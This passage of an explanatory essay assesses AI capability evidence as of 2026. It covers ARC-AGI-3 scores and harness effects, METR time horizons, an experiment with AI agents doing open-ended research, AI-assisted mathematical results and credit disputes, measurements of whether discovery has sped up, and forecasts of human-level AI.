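The first point identifies an error in the study, but the main result still holds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet already failed the river puzzle with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves, and typically made its first mistake after about four. The length limit does not explain the collapse either, because most models failed before nine disks, which need only about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen accepts this and now argues that models cut long answers short well before they have to. The program is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming textbook exercise and a model could have memorised the solution.

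Small slips explain part of the collapse because they add up, as in LeCun's argument about tokens. A model that makes one mistake in every hundred moves will finish five disks without error about 73 per cent of the time, eight disks 8 per cent of the time, and nine disks less than 1 per cent of the time. That looks like a sudden failure of reasoning, even though the error rate per move is constant. The measured drop was steeper, since Claude was nearly perfect at five disks, but with ten disks its first error did often come around move 100. Slips cannot explain the results on the river puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few large river puzzles because these are rare on the web. The study's best evidence for pattern-matching is that the models did far better on the puzzle that people have written about most.

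The study used models from early 2025, and later ones are much better at puzzles of a related kind. In ARC-AGI-2, a test released in March 2025, models must find the hidden rule that turns one coloured grid into another, often in several steps. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a verified score of 90.4 per cent for that model. However, ARC Prize suspects that leading models have trained, deliberately or not, on many similar grids. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 used ARC's number codes for the colours, although the instructions mentioned neither ARC nor the codes. High scores could therefore reflect practice as well as reasoning.

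### A game without instructions

The foundation designed its next test to make such practice less useful. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small video games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Each turn, the player presses one of a few keys or selects a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols, and rely only on ideas that people have from early childhood, such as the idea that objects persist and can block each other. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. Most of the games are private and deliberately different from the public examples.

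The scoring follows Chollet's idea that intelligence is efficiency in acquiring new skills. For each level a system completes, let $h$ be the number of actions in the human baseline, taken from people playing for the first time, and $a$ the number the system used. Its score for the level is

$$S = \left(\min\left(1.15, \frac{h}{a}\right)\right)^2$$

A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25 per cent, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1 per cent, so trying everything until something works scores almost nothing. Thinking does not lower the score, because only actions that affect the game count. The baseline is demanding. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48 per cent on the public games, even though people can solve all of them.

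| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3%, on the easier public games only |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The standard harness gives every company's model the same simple set-up, which carries forward only the notes the model writes. The provider's harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarises old material when the record gets too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that, in the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its reasoning after every action and had to work out the game again. It also lost its oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the record raised its score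 on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent and cut the amount it wrote to a sixth.

The gap between Astra's two scores is therefore mostly due to a difference in memory. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra on its lowest reasoning setting scored 96.7 per cent in OpenAI's harness, well above its best score in the standard one. TNW also admits that it, like other outlets, had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the two scores came from different harnesses. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7 per cent and Sol's 7.8 per cent, still a large gain in about two months.

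A harness can also help by supplying the strategy, which would be cheating. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on one game and zero on another with a harness that researchers had built around a few of the public games. OpenAI's harness contains nothing about any particular game. Human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so 99.9 per cent seems the better measure of whether Astra can work out an unfamiliar game alone. The standard harness is better for comparing companies. Astra's lower score with it also shows a real weakness, that Astra does not reliably write down what it will need later.

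ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in OpenAI's harness Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI learned to finish the games. In a separate trial where it could run code, Astra wrote a maze solver for one game, added rules for combat and moving guards, and compared its predictions with what happened in the game. Writing such a program is hard to describe as recall of a solved problem, and it would also be a sensible way to solve a Tower of Hanoi puzzle that takes a thousand moves.

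Even on these games, high scores may partly reflect training on similar material. The Decoder considered this a plausible cause when Claude Opus 5 quadrupled the record in July, and reported that independent tests suggested narrower gains. Astra was also expensive to run, at about 475 dollars a game in the standard harness, while the foundation paid its human testers about 13 dollars a game before bonuses.

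*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a report in a small technology outlet, says that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100 per cent with a provider's harness. The games can measure little further improvement in that set-up. ARC Prize does not consider Astra an AGI, because the games are small, follow fixed rules and always have a goal that someone designed.

### How long a task can a model finish?

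An ARC game takes a person minutes, and research projects take months. METR's time horizon measures length directly, in four steps.

1. METR collects tasks, most of them in software, with a clear test of success.
2. Skilled people do the tasks, and METR records how long they take.
3. An AI model attempts each task several times.
4. METR fits a curve to the results, which shows how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

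A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. Length here means how long the task would take a person, and the model may finish much sooner.

METR put the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. At a success rate of 80 per cent, the horizon was only about three hours. To see why the two differ so much, let $P$ be the chance of success on a task that takes a person $t$ hours, and $H$ the 50 per cent horizon. The fitted curve has the form

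$$\frac{P}{1-P} = \left(\frac{H}{t}\right)^k$$

where $k$ says how steeply success falls with length. At 80 per cent, the left-hand side is 4. With $H = 16$ and $t = 3$, $k$ comes to about 0.8, which is a gentle slope. The same curve would put the 90 per cent horizon at a little over an hour and the 99 per cent horizon at about four minutes. These last two figures are rough, because they extend the curve beyond the measured points and treat 16 hours as exact.

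A model has more chances to fail on longer tasks, but that explains only part of the gap. If a model failed at a constant rate per hour of human work, its 80 per cent horizon would be about a third of its 50 per cent horizon, or roughly five hours for Mythos. The measured figure is three hours, which suggests that the model's failures are also uneven, with Mythos failing some short tasks and completing some long ones, as one would expect from a system with jagged abilities.

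The success rate that matters depends on how easy failures are to spot. If nobody can easily check the result, even 80 per cent may be too low. METR's tasks are also neater than most real work, where Naam found far shorter time horizons.

METR regards figures above 16 hours as unreliable because its set has too few tasks that long. When a model completes nearly everything in the set, the curve doesn't fall to 50 per cent within the range of the tasks. The estimated crossing point could then be 20 hours or 200, depending mostly on the assumed shape of the curve. Longer tasks would fix this, but to time one person on a single 200-hour task, METR would have to pay for five weeks of skilled work, and it would need several people and many tasks.

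The 50 per cent figures were already uncertain for somewhat weaker models. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 forum post, noticed that Claude Opus 4.6 had jumped ahead of the earlier trend at 50 per cent but not at 80 per cent, and one said that some METR staff suspected measurement noise. Time horizons can show that the best current models finish many tasks that would take a person a working day or more, but they can no longer rank those models reliably.

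### Six days on an open question

Research often lacks the test of success that long software tasks still have. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment that Salvaggio cites, which shows where unaided work breaks down. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how to control the "personas" that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data given to a type of model that works on tables have changed in character. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, separate credit for experiments and full web access. The human researchers then marked its paper as if they were reviewing it for the conference.

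The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines, and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who had made predictions about this wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. But the researchers rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6, because they found the experiments poorly motivated and the writing close to unreadable.

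The agents started with sensible ideas, much like those of the human researchers. They tested these ideas on small or artificial data sets, got weak results, and gave up on the most ambitious ones within ten hours. The agent working on personas had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents spent less than half of their money for model use.

Criticism from AI reviewers didn't help the agents much. The agents could send drafts to several reviewers, including a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. That copy never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, when they should have redesigned the study. Kirgis and colleagues note that if AI reviewers can recognise good research, developers could use their verdicts to train agents.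 But both papers were bad, so the experiment cannot show whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. They had also spent months on their own answers and might have preferred them. Still, the scores were so low that bias is unlikely to have changed the verdict. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own harness, failed in nearly all the same ways. Neither model is the best available now, and ARC-AGI-3 scores rose over the summer, so Astra might not fail as badly. Repeating the experiment with newer models would be more informative than another benchmark score.

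OpenAI's figures for its own research are more favourable. In September 2026 the company announced a "research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The intern works under human direction, and people still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed a person to intervene. If the system succeeded at 60 per cent of such tasks, for example, it completed fewer than 30 per cent without help. The share does not show whether people gave one-line clarifications or had to help when the system was stuck. OpenAI's claims also rest on its own measurements.

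### Choosing what is worth doing

In all these tests, people had already decided what was worth doing. METR sets the task, and Kirgis and colleagues took their questions from human researchers. ARC-AGI-3 comes a little closer to testing undirected work, since Astra had to discover the goal of each game, but a designer had chosen that goal. A system could excel at such work and still need people to tell it which problems deserve a month of computing. That choice matters a great deal in AI research, because experiments use scarce chips and most ideas fail. The failures that Kirgis and colleagues found are partly failures of this kind of judgement.

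A test of choosing would give an AI system a field and a budget but no question. It might work as follows.

1. The system and a group of experienced researchers each propose 20 projects in the same area, with the same limit on cost.
2. An editor rewrites all 40 in one style, so that nobody can tell who proposed what.
3. A lottery picks ten from each side. A panel's favourites would not do, because the panel's taste would then affect the result.
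4. The same mixed teams of people and AI agents carry out all 20.
5. A year later, experts who do not know the source of each project judge what it found, and the organisers count how often other researchers have used the results.

With ten projects on each side, a single lucky success could decide the outcome. The test would therefore reveal only a large difference, and the organisers would have to repeat it in several fields. They should also let the system stop its own projects early and move the money elsewhere, and compare those decisions with the researchers'.

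A version that takes days instead of a year could use projects that a laboratory has finished but not published. The system would receive only the original proposals and rank them by predicted success. However, this would test only whether the system can recognise a good idea that a person has already had.

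## Whether AI systems have produced new concepts

Having a good idea is harder than recognising one, and some researchers argue that AI built in the present way cannot form new concepts at all. By late 2026 there was a good deal of evidence to set against that argument, most of it from mathematics. Three tests help in judging it:

- Novelty: the result was not already in the literature.
- Method: the result brings a new definition or a new way of working, and not only an answer.
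- Uptake: other researchers use it in their own work.

The American mathematician C. E. Shannon's 1948 definition of information passes all of these tests. Nobody had measured information that way before, engineers could use it to calculate how much a noisy telephone line can carry, and a field grew out of it. A long multiplication that nobody has done before is new but provides no method. Uptake takes the longest to judge, so a result from October 2026 has not failed that test just because nobody had used it by November.

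### Move 37

The best-known example of machine creativity dates from March 2016, when AlphaGo played the second of five games against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players. AlphaGo's move 37 was a "shoulder hit" (a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone) on the fifth line from the edge. Players normally avoided shoulder hits on that line because they let the opponent take a lot of territory along the side. Some commentators thought the program had made a mistake. Lee took more than ten minutes to reply, and he lost the game.

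AlphaGo estimated that the move was very rare among human players, but not wholly new. The move also applied to a single position and came with no stated principle. The players who studied the game had to work one out, roughly that influence over the centre of the board could be worth more than they had assumed.

There is better evidence that human players have taken up ideas from AI. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves made by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play had hardly changed for decades, but it rose after superhuman Go programs appeared, and players tried more moves that nobody had made before. These changes came from Go programs in general, so move 37 explains only part of them.

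Schut and colleagues looked for new concepts in AlphaZero, a related program that taught itself chess. They searched its network for patterns of activity that guided its play but did not appear in human games. They then showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated these patterns, together with AlphaZero's moves, and all four did better on new positions of the same kind. The sample was small, and practice could explain some of the gain. Still, the result is consistent with the program having formed concepts that people lacked. It also suggests that a machine can have a useful concept without being able to state it.

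### Research ideas before and after the work

Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, whereas a researcher must decide what to try. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared AI and human proposals in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle language. Forty-nine specialists wrote one proposal each, and an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same seven topics. A language model rewrote all the proposals in one style, and 79 specialists scored them without knowing which were the AI's. On a scale of 1 to 10, the AI's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The human ideas scored slightly higher for feasibility, but that difference could have been due to chance.

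The comparison slightly favoured the AI, because most of the human writers had thought of their idea on the spot and did not consider it their best. Only about 200 of every 4,000 ideas the agent generated were distinct.

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), by the same team, tested how well the ideas worked in practice. The team recruited 43 researchers to carry out proposals assigned at random, 24 from the AI and 19 from people. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, which other specialists reviewed without knowing where the idea came from. The average overall score of the AI's ideas fell from about 5.4 as proposals to 3.4 as finished projects, while the average for the human ideas fell from about 4.6 to 4.0. The AI's lead in novelty also disappeared.

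The remaining difference was too small to show that the human ideas were better. But reviewers of the finished papers could see flaws that readers of the proposals could not, such as a failed experiment or a missing comparison with simpler methods. An idea may also look original because others tried it and gave it up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so its scores are a poor guide to current models, but the fall in those scores is still a good reason not to judge originality from a summary.

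### The problems of Paul Erdős

Mathematics is easier to judge because a computer can check whether a proof is correct, though not whether it is new. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues these problems, objected that "open" on his site meant only that he knew of no solution, and that GPT-5 had found solutions in papers he did not know about. GPT-5 had done a useful literature search but had not discovered any solutions itself.

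A year later, AI models did solve some open problems. Epoch AI asked Bloom to pick the most important and difficult of the 652 problems still unsolved in August 2026, and he chose 68. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that each of five models got one attempt at each problem, with a budget of 300 dollars and a time limit of 72 hours. The models had no human help during an attempt and had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks that every step follows from earlier ones. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none. In further attempts, most of them with larger budgets, Astra solved three more. The five solutions cost over 220,000 dollars in all, including the many failed attempts.

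One of the five settles the first problem on Bloom's list, which concerns sets of positive whole numbers in which every way of choosing some of them gives a different total. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 are the obvious example, but 3, 5, 6 and 7 also work, and their largest number is 7 instead of 8. Erdős conjectured that such reductions are limited, and that the largest of $n$ such numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of $2^n$. Astra disproved this in two of its four attempts. This is a new answer to a famous question, but whether the construction behind it is a new method depends on what mathematicians can do with it, and they had not yet had time to study it when Epoch published the result.

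Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October, many from one large release by OpenAI. That count includes solutions by anyone at any cost, so it cannot be compared with Astra's two. Even so, a quarter of the problems were solved in under three months, and Bloom had picked problems whose solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

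The strongest case for a new method predates Epoch's test. Erdős conjectured that, for $n$ points on a flat surface, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than $n$. In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved this in 18 pages. According to Quanta Magazine, the argument used a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before, and related techniques solved other important problems within days. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* also credits the disproof with inspiring further work, though the company is not a neutral judge.

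This result therefore does well on novelty and uptake. Its method connects existing fields in a new way, which Boden would call combination. Mathematicians value such connections very highly, so this is a considerable achievement, but the concepts in both fields already existed.

Astra's ten results of August 2026 were less clearly new than OpenAI first claimed. The company said that there had been no progress on the main result for these problems in at least ten years. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* describes two exceptions. One result improves the best estimate of how tightly balls can fill a space of 1,000 or more dimensions, but its key argument had appeared in a 2016 paper by Stephen Miller and a collaborator. The other constructs a group (a type of algebraic object) that simpler groups cannot approximate in a certain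 way, combining ideas from papers of 2016 and 2019. OpenAI later corrected its announcement. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, still called the second result "creative and at the same time elementary". The answers were new, but poor citation had hidden that central ideas came from earlier work.

### A fluid that reaches infinite speed

OpenAI's most famous result concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For a fluid that nobody can compress, they are

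$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u = -\nabla p + \nu\,\Delta u + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0$$

Here $u$ is the fluid's velocity at each point, $p$ is its pressure, $\nu$ measures its viscosity (internal friction) and $f$ is any outside force, such as stirring. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars to anyone who could settle whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. Under the prize's rules, a blow-up counts even if a smooth outside force pushes the fluid.

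It is easy to write down a flow that blows up and then choose $f$ to make the two sides equal, but $f$ normally becomes infinite too. The flow's enormous terms must cancel precisely enough to leave a smooth force. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal system had found such a flow, a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches as it shrinks.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) shows that AI did the mathematics, while people decided which problem looked promising and where to put the computing power. The researchers began after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Clay problems. They had separate groups of AI agents try to prove smoothness and to disprove it. When about 100 agents solved a related problem for fluids without viscosity, the researchers moved agents over from other projects and gave them that solution. They also used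 another AI tool to gather the best insights from each group and pass them on. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and finished 88 hours after the start.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had spent years building flows from an endless series of layers. Each layer is well behaved, but together they blow up. By 2023 the pair had done this for a version of the equations without viscosity, but the force they needed was rough. The AI's contribution was to make the force smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official statement of the problem, was thrilled by the solution and called the two men the heroes of the story.

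Whether OpenAI reached its result independently is also disputed. Hours before its announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had released AI-assisted results on related equations. They had kept drafts in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had drawn on them. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the work before its release, but that it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, OpenAI later said that an internal investigation had ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's prompts, a finding that outsiders cannot check.

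The proof seems sound. OpenAI published a Lean version, and Clay said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled". However, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code and the written paper do not match. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The mismatch matters because mathematicians who want to reuse the method learn it from the paper.

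OpenAI did the same on a larger scale on 6 October, publishing 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model. TNW's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* reports that many include Lean proofs and that OpenAI warned the rest may contain errors. Most of the manuscripts are therefore hard to judge by any of the three tests. An expert who needed a week to understand each one would take about 14 years to get through them all.

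Three weeks later, OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, the equations behind three of the four known forces of nature, is mathematically sound. This is part of another Clay problem, which also asks for a proof that the theory has a "mass gap", meaning that it predicts no massless particles. A committee of five physicists declared themselves satisfied on 10 November after checking that the Lean code stated the right problem, though they do not claim to understand the 1,147-page argument. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the proof builds on techniques from the 1980s by Tadeusz Balaban. Edward Witten, who helped to formulate the problem, believes that ten people like Balaban would have finished the work by the 1990s. Here too, AI completed a difficult programme that a person had designed.

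### The zeros of the Riemann zeta function

The zeros of the Riemann zeta function, the inputs for which it equals zero, determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the zeros that matter lie on a single vertical line in the plane of complex numbers. Mathematicians have not been able to prove this, so they have tried to prove it for as large a share of the zeros as possible. The record had risen slowly to 41.6 per cent when, in August 2026, an unreleased version of Claude raised it to 67.2 per cent.

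The result extends an argument that Hugh Montgomery published in 1973. Some zeros might be repeated, and $m$ is the number of times a zero occurs, so $m = 1$ for a "simple" zero. Assuming Riemann's conjecture, Montgomery showed that the average of $m$ over all the zeros is at most $4/3$. The quantity $2 - m$ is 1 for a simple zero and 0 or less for any other, so its average cannot exceed the share of simple zeros. That gives

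$$\text{share of simple zeros} \ge 2 - \tfrac{4}{3} = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

In *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function*, Claude reaches two thirds without the assumption and shows that those zeros also lie on the line. A refinement of Montgomery's argument raises the figure to 67.25 per cent. Without the assumption, any zeros off the line could upset the average. These zeros come in mirror-image pairs, and Claude dealt with them using Sylvester's law of inertia, a nineteenth-century theorem about matrices. Anthropic acknowledges that the result draws heavily on recent papers by human mathematicians who had already begun to remove the assumption from Montgomery's techniques.

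People had asked the question long before, but nobody told Claude to work on it. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis itself and left the mathematical choices to it. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) reproduces three and a half hours of the work. A copy of Claude, briefed by the main system to develop one idea, found that the idea did not work. It then used the same mathematical object in a way the brief had not suggested and claimed an intermediate result of one half. This is the clearest record so far of a system changing its own approach, something the agents tested by Kirgis and colleagues did badly. However, Anthropic selected the document, and it leaves out the model's private reasoning.

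Scientific American reported that mathematicians were impressed, but it stressed that Riemann's conjecture was no closer to a proof. Then, on 20 November, Alpöge posted a four-page note in which he said that he and Claude had proved it. If he is right, all the zeros are on the line and the August record is obsolete.

According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge chose the approach, working from a simpler version of the problem that he already understood, and Claude supplied key steps that he could not yet fully explain. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times reports that two organisations that support Lean certified the statement and the proof on 21 November. The later article says nobody outside the team had reported confirming the statement, but it does not mention the certificate. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford,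 put the chance that the proof is correct at 98 or 99 per cent.

The conjecture may therefore be settled without any gain in understanding yet. Maynard said mathematicians had really wanted to know why it was true. Alpöge himself expects most of the argument to prove unnecessary once somebody finds a simpler proof. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Frank Calegari of Chicago defended the release and wrote that the work could now begin. The code may contain a new concept, but nobody can use it elsewhere until somebody extracts it.

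### A disputed enzyme

Biology has no equivalent of Lean, and novelty can be hard to establish even after a careful literature search. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. Enzymes are molecules, mostly proteins, that speed up chemical reactions in living things. The New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* reported that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and said it had shared its findings with Claude.

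The two accounts are compatible. Claude could have reached the result from other evidence, or the group's unpublished work could have influenced it. A search of published papers cannot show which happened, because the group's findings were not in them. Dated records of what the group told Claude, and of what Claude had access to when it did the work, would be better evidence. The same difficulty arises in the Navier–Stokes dispute. As more scientists discuss unfinished work with AI systems, an idea's absence from the literature becomes weaker evidence that the AI system originated it.

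### Has discovery as a whole sped up?

Famous examples show AI at its best, but not how often it performs that well. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush, therefore examines whole fields. It collects public records of discoveries over many years and looks for a change of pace around January 2026, whether or not anyone had credited AI.

Reports of security flaws rose most sharply.

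| Software | Flaws reported in all of 2025 | Flaws reported in part of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| cURL, which transfers data | 9 | 36, by 24 June |
| OpenSSL, which encrypts data | 6 | 39, by 5 August |
| Firefox, a web browser | 210 | 342, by 4 August |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927, by 11 August |

AI probably caused much of the rise in reported security flaws in cURL and OpenSSL, where it is credited in a large share of the reports. It is credited in only 1.3 per cent of the Microsoft reports, so more spending on security or unreported use of AI may explain that increase. Most of the flaws AI found in cURL were minor. In any case, a security flaw is a new instance of something programmers already understand, so finding one rarely involves a new concept.

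METR found a likely acceleration in mathematics, but it is hard to measure. Monthly submissions in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things, roughly doubled between January and July 2026, but the number of papers doesn't measure their quality. AI also helped resolve three questions from well-known lists of open problems. The lists are too short to give a reliable rate, and the study came out before OpenAI's 722 manuscripts.

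The records for algorithms are the most relevant to self-improving AI, and none of the seven that Cunningham and Rush examined showed a clear acceleration. One came from a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on fixed hardware. AI's five recorded contributions accounted for a fairly small share of the progress. In another contest, to train an image classifier, an AI system cut the record time by about 23 per cent, but people had made larger improvements before. Every improvement so far to the theoretical speed limit for multiplying large matrices has come from a human proof. AlphaEvolve's faster methods address a different problem, multiplying matrices of particular sizes.

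Cunningham and Rush find the result puzzling, because one team had reported in January that a simple AI system beat the record on all five optimisation problems it tried. They suggest four explanations: people spend far more on AI in some fields, AI is better at some kinds of problem, companies keep discoveries secret, and some of the data are too poor to reveal a change. METR's later finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before is consistent with secrecy but doesn't prove it, since a company can also improve its models by running more experiments with known methods. AI agents collected and analysed all the data for the study, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain.

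### Could a model of 1911 find general relativity?

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested a stricter test of originality. Researchers would train a model only on what people knew up to about 1911, then see whether it arrives at general relativity, the theory Einstein completed in 1915 that explains gravity as the curvature of space and time. General relativity clearly passes the tests of novelty, method and uptake, and the model could not repeat it from its training text.

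Success would refute the claim that a system trained on human writing can never form a deep new concept. But it would show less than it seems to about where such concepts start, because a model with a 1911 cut-off would already have much of what Einstein had. By 1907 he had published one of his main assumptions, that a person in free fall does not feel gravity, and in 1911 he used it to predict that gravity bends light. The geometry of curved spaces was also in print, and astronomers had long known that Mercury's orbit drifts by about 43 seconds of arc a century more than Newton's theory predicts. The model would still need to work out that gravity is curvature and find the right equations. Zahavy thinks the hard part is inventing the assumptions, so he might reasonably ask for a cut-off of 1904.

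Failure would prove little, because a model with a 1911 cut-off would be weak simply for lack of suitable training material. Even talkie, with its cut-off of 1930, had only about 2 per cent as much training text as the leading models of early 2024, and an earlier cut-off would leave less. Most of the old text has nothing to do with physics. Developers also make today's models good at reasoning by training them on large sets of modern problems. For a 1911 model, they would have to build a replacement set that contained no later physics.

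Leaks would be hard to prevent. A modern preface to an old book, or a wrongly dated journal, could give away the answer. So could a prompt, since the people writing it know what they hope to find. If the model proposed 10,000 theories and a physicist picked out the right one, the success would depend largely on the physicist's hindsight. A fair test would require the model to choose one theory by itself and use it to calculate Mercury's drift. It would also cover several discoveries with different cut-off dates, because a single success or failure could be luck.

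No one appears to have run the full test. In late 2025, a team led from the University of Zurich announced Ranke-4B, a small family of models that includes one with a cut-off of 1913. The team built the models for historical research, and at 4 billion parameters they are far too small for a fair attempt at general relativity.

Open problems avoid the risk of leaks, because nobody knows the answer. The mass gap in Yang–Mills theory may be the best test of this kind. AI could follow Balaban's techniques to show that the theory is sound, but Mint reports that Witten sees no comparable starting point for the mass gap and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off". If an AI system found a solution soon, it would probably have had to supply a central idea that no person had given it.

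## What forecasts of the date say, and how far to trust them

Witten's guess about the mass gap is one expert's forecast about one problem, but research groups have collected thousands of guesses about AI as a whole. A few groups calculate a date from trends or from a model of AI research. Nearly all of these forecasts are about human-level AI or the automation of AI research. Forecasting superintelligence also requires an estimate of how long after those milestones it would arrive, which most forecasters leave out.

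### What each forecast is about

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed machine-learning researchers since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes its fourth round, based on answers from 1,580 researchers in December 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the latest answers from a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record at predicting events. The website Metaculus combines predictions from anyone who wants to take part. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews.

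The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI will take over programming and then research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised the group's dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic.

| Source | Date made | What is forecast | Median | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, from Portfolio | December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 | Science continues without major disruption |
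| AI Impacts survey, from Portfolio | December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2098 | Science continues without major disruption |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050 | Only if this happens before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2047 | Only if this happens before 2100 |
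| Metaculus | July 2026 | A "weakly general" AI passes a set of tests | August 2028 | None |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | The first "general AI system", which must also handle a robotics task | October 2032 | None |
| Cybernews poll, from Playtech | October 2026 | AGI at the level of a well-trained person | In three to five years | None |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, from Lifland and colleagues | August 2026 | AI that can replace all of a company's AI researchers | End of 2028 | Progress as fast as is technically feasible |
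| Lifland and colleagues, all authors | November 2026 | AI that can replace all of a company's AI researchers | 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |

None of the forecasts in the table is of superintelligence, and they define human-level AI differently. The Forecasting Research Institute uses a demanding definition, under which AGI must beat a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of a person. A system that matched a typical human would presumably come sooner. The AI Futures forecast is for something narrower, a system that could replace every researcher at an AI company but might still be bad at running a hospital.

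The institute's dates are also easy to misread, because they assume that AGI arrives this century. The median expert gives that an 80 per cent chance. If it happens, the chance that it happens by 2050 is one half, so the overall chance by 2050 is roughly

$$0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$$

The same calculation gives about 20 per cent by 2039 and 60 per cent by 2065. The year in which AGI becomes more likely than not therefore falls somewhere between 2050 and 2065. (Medians from separate questions do not combine exactly, so these are rough figures.)

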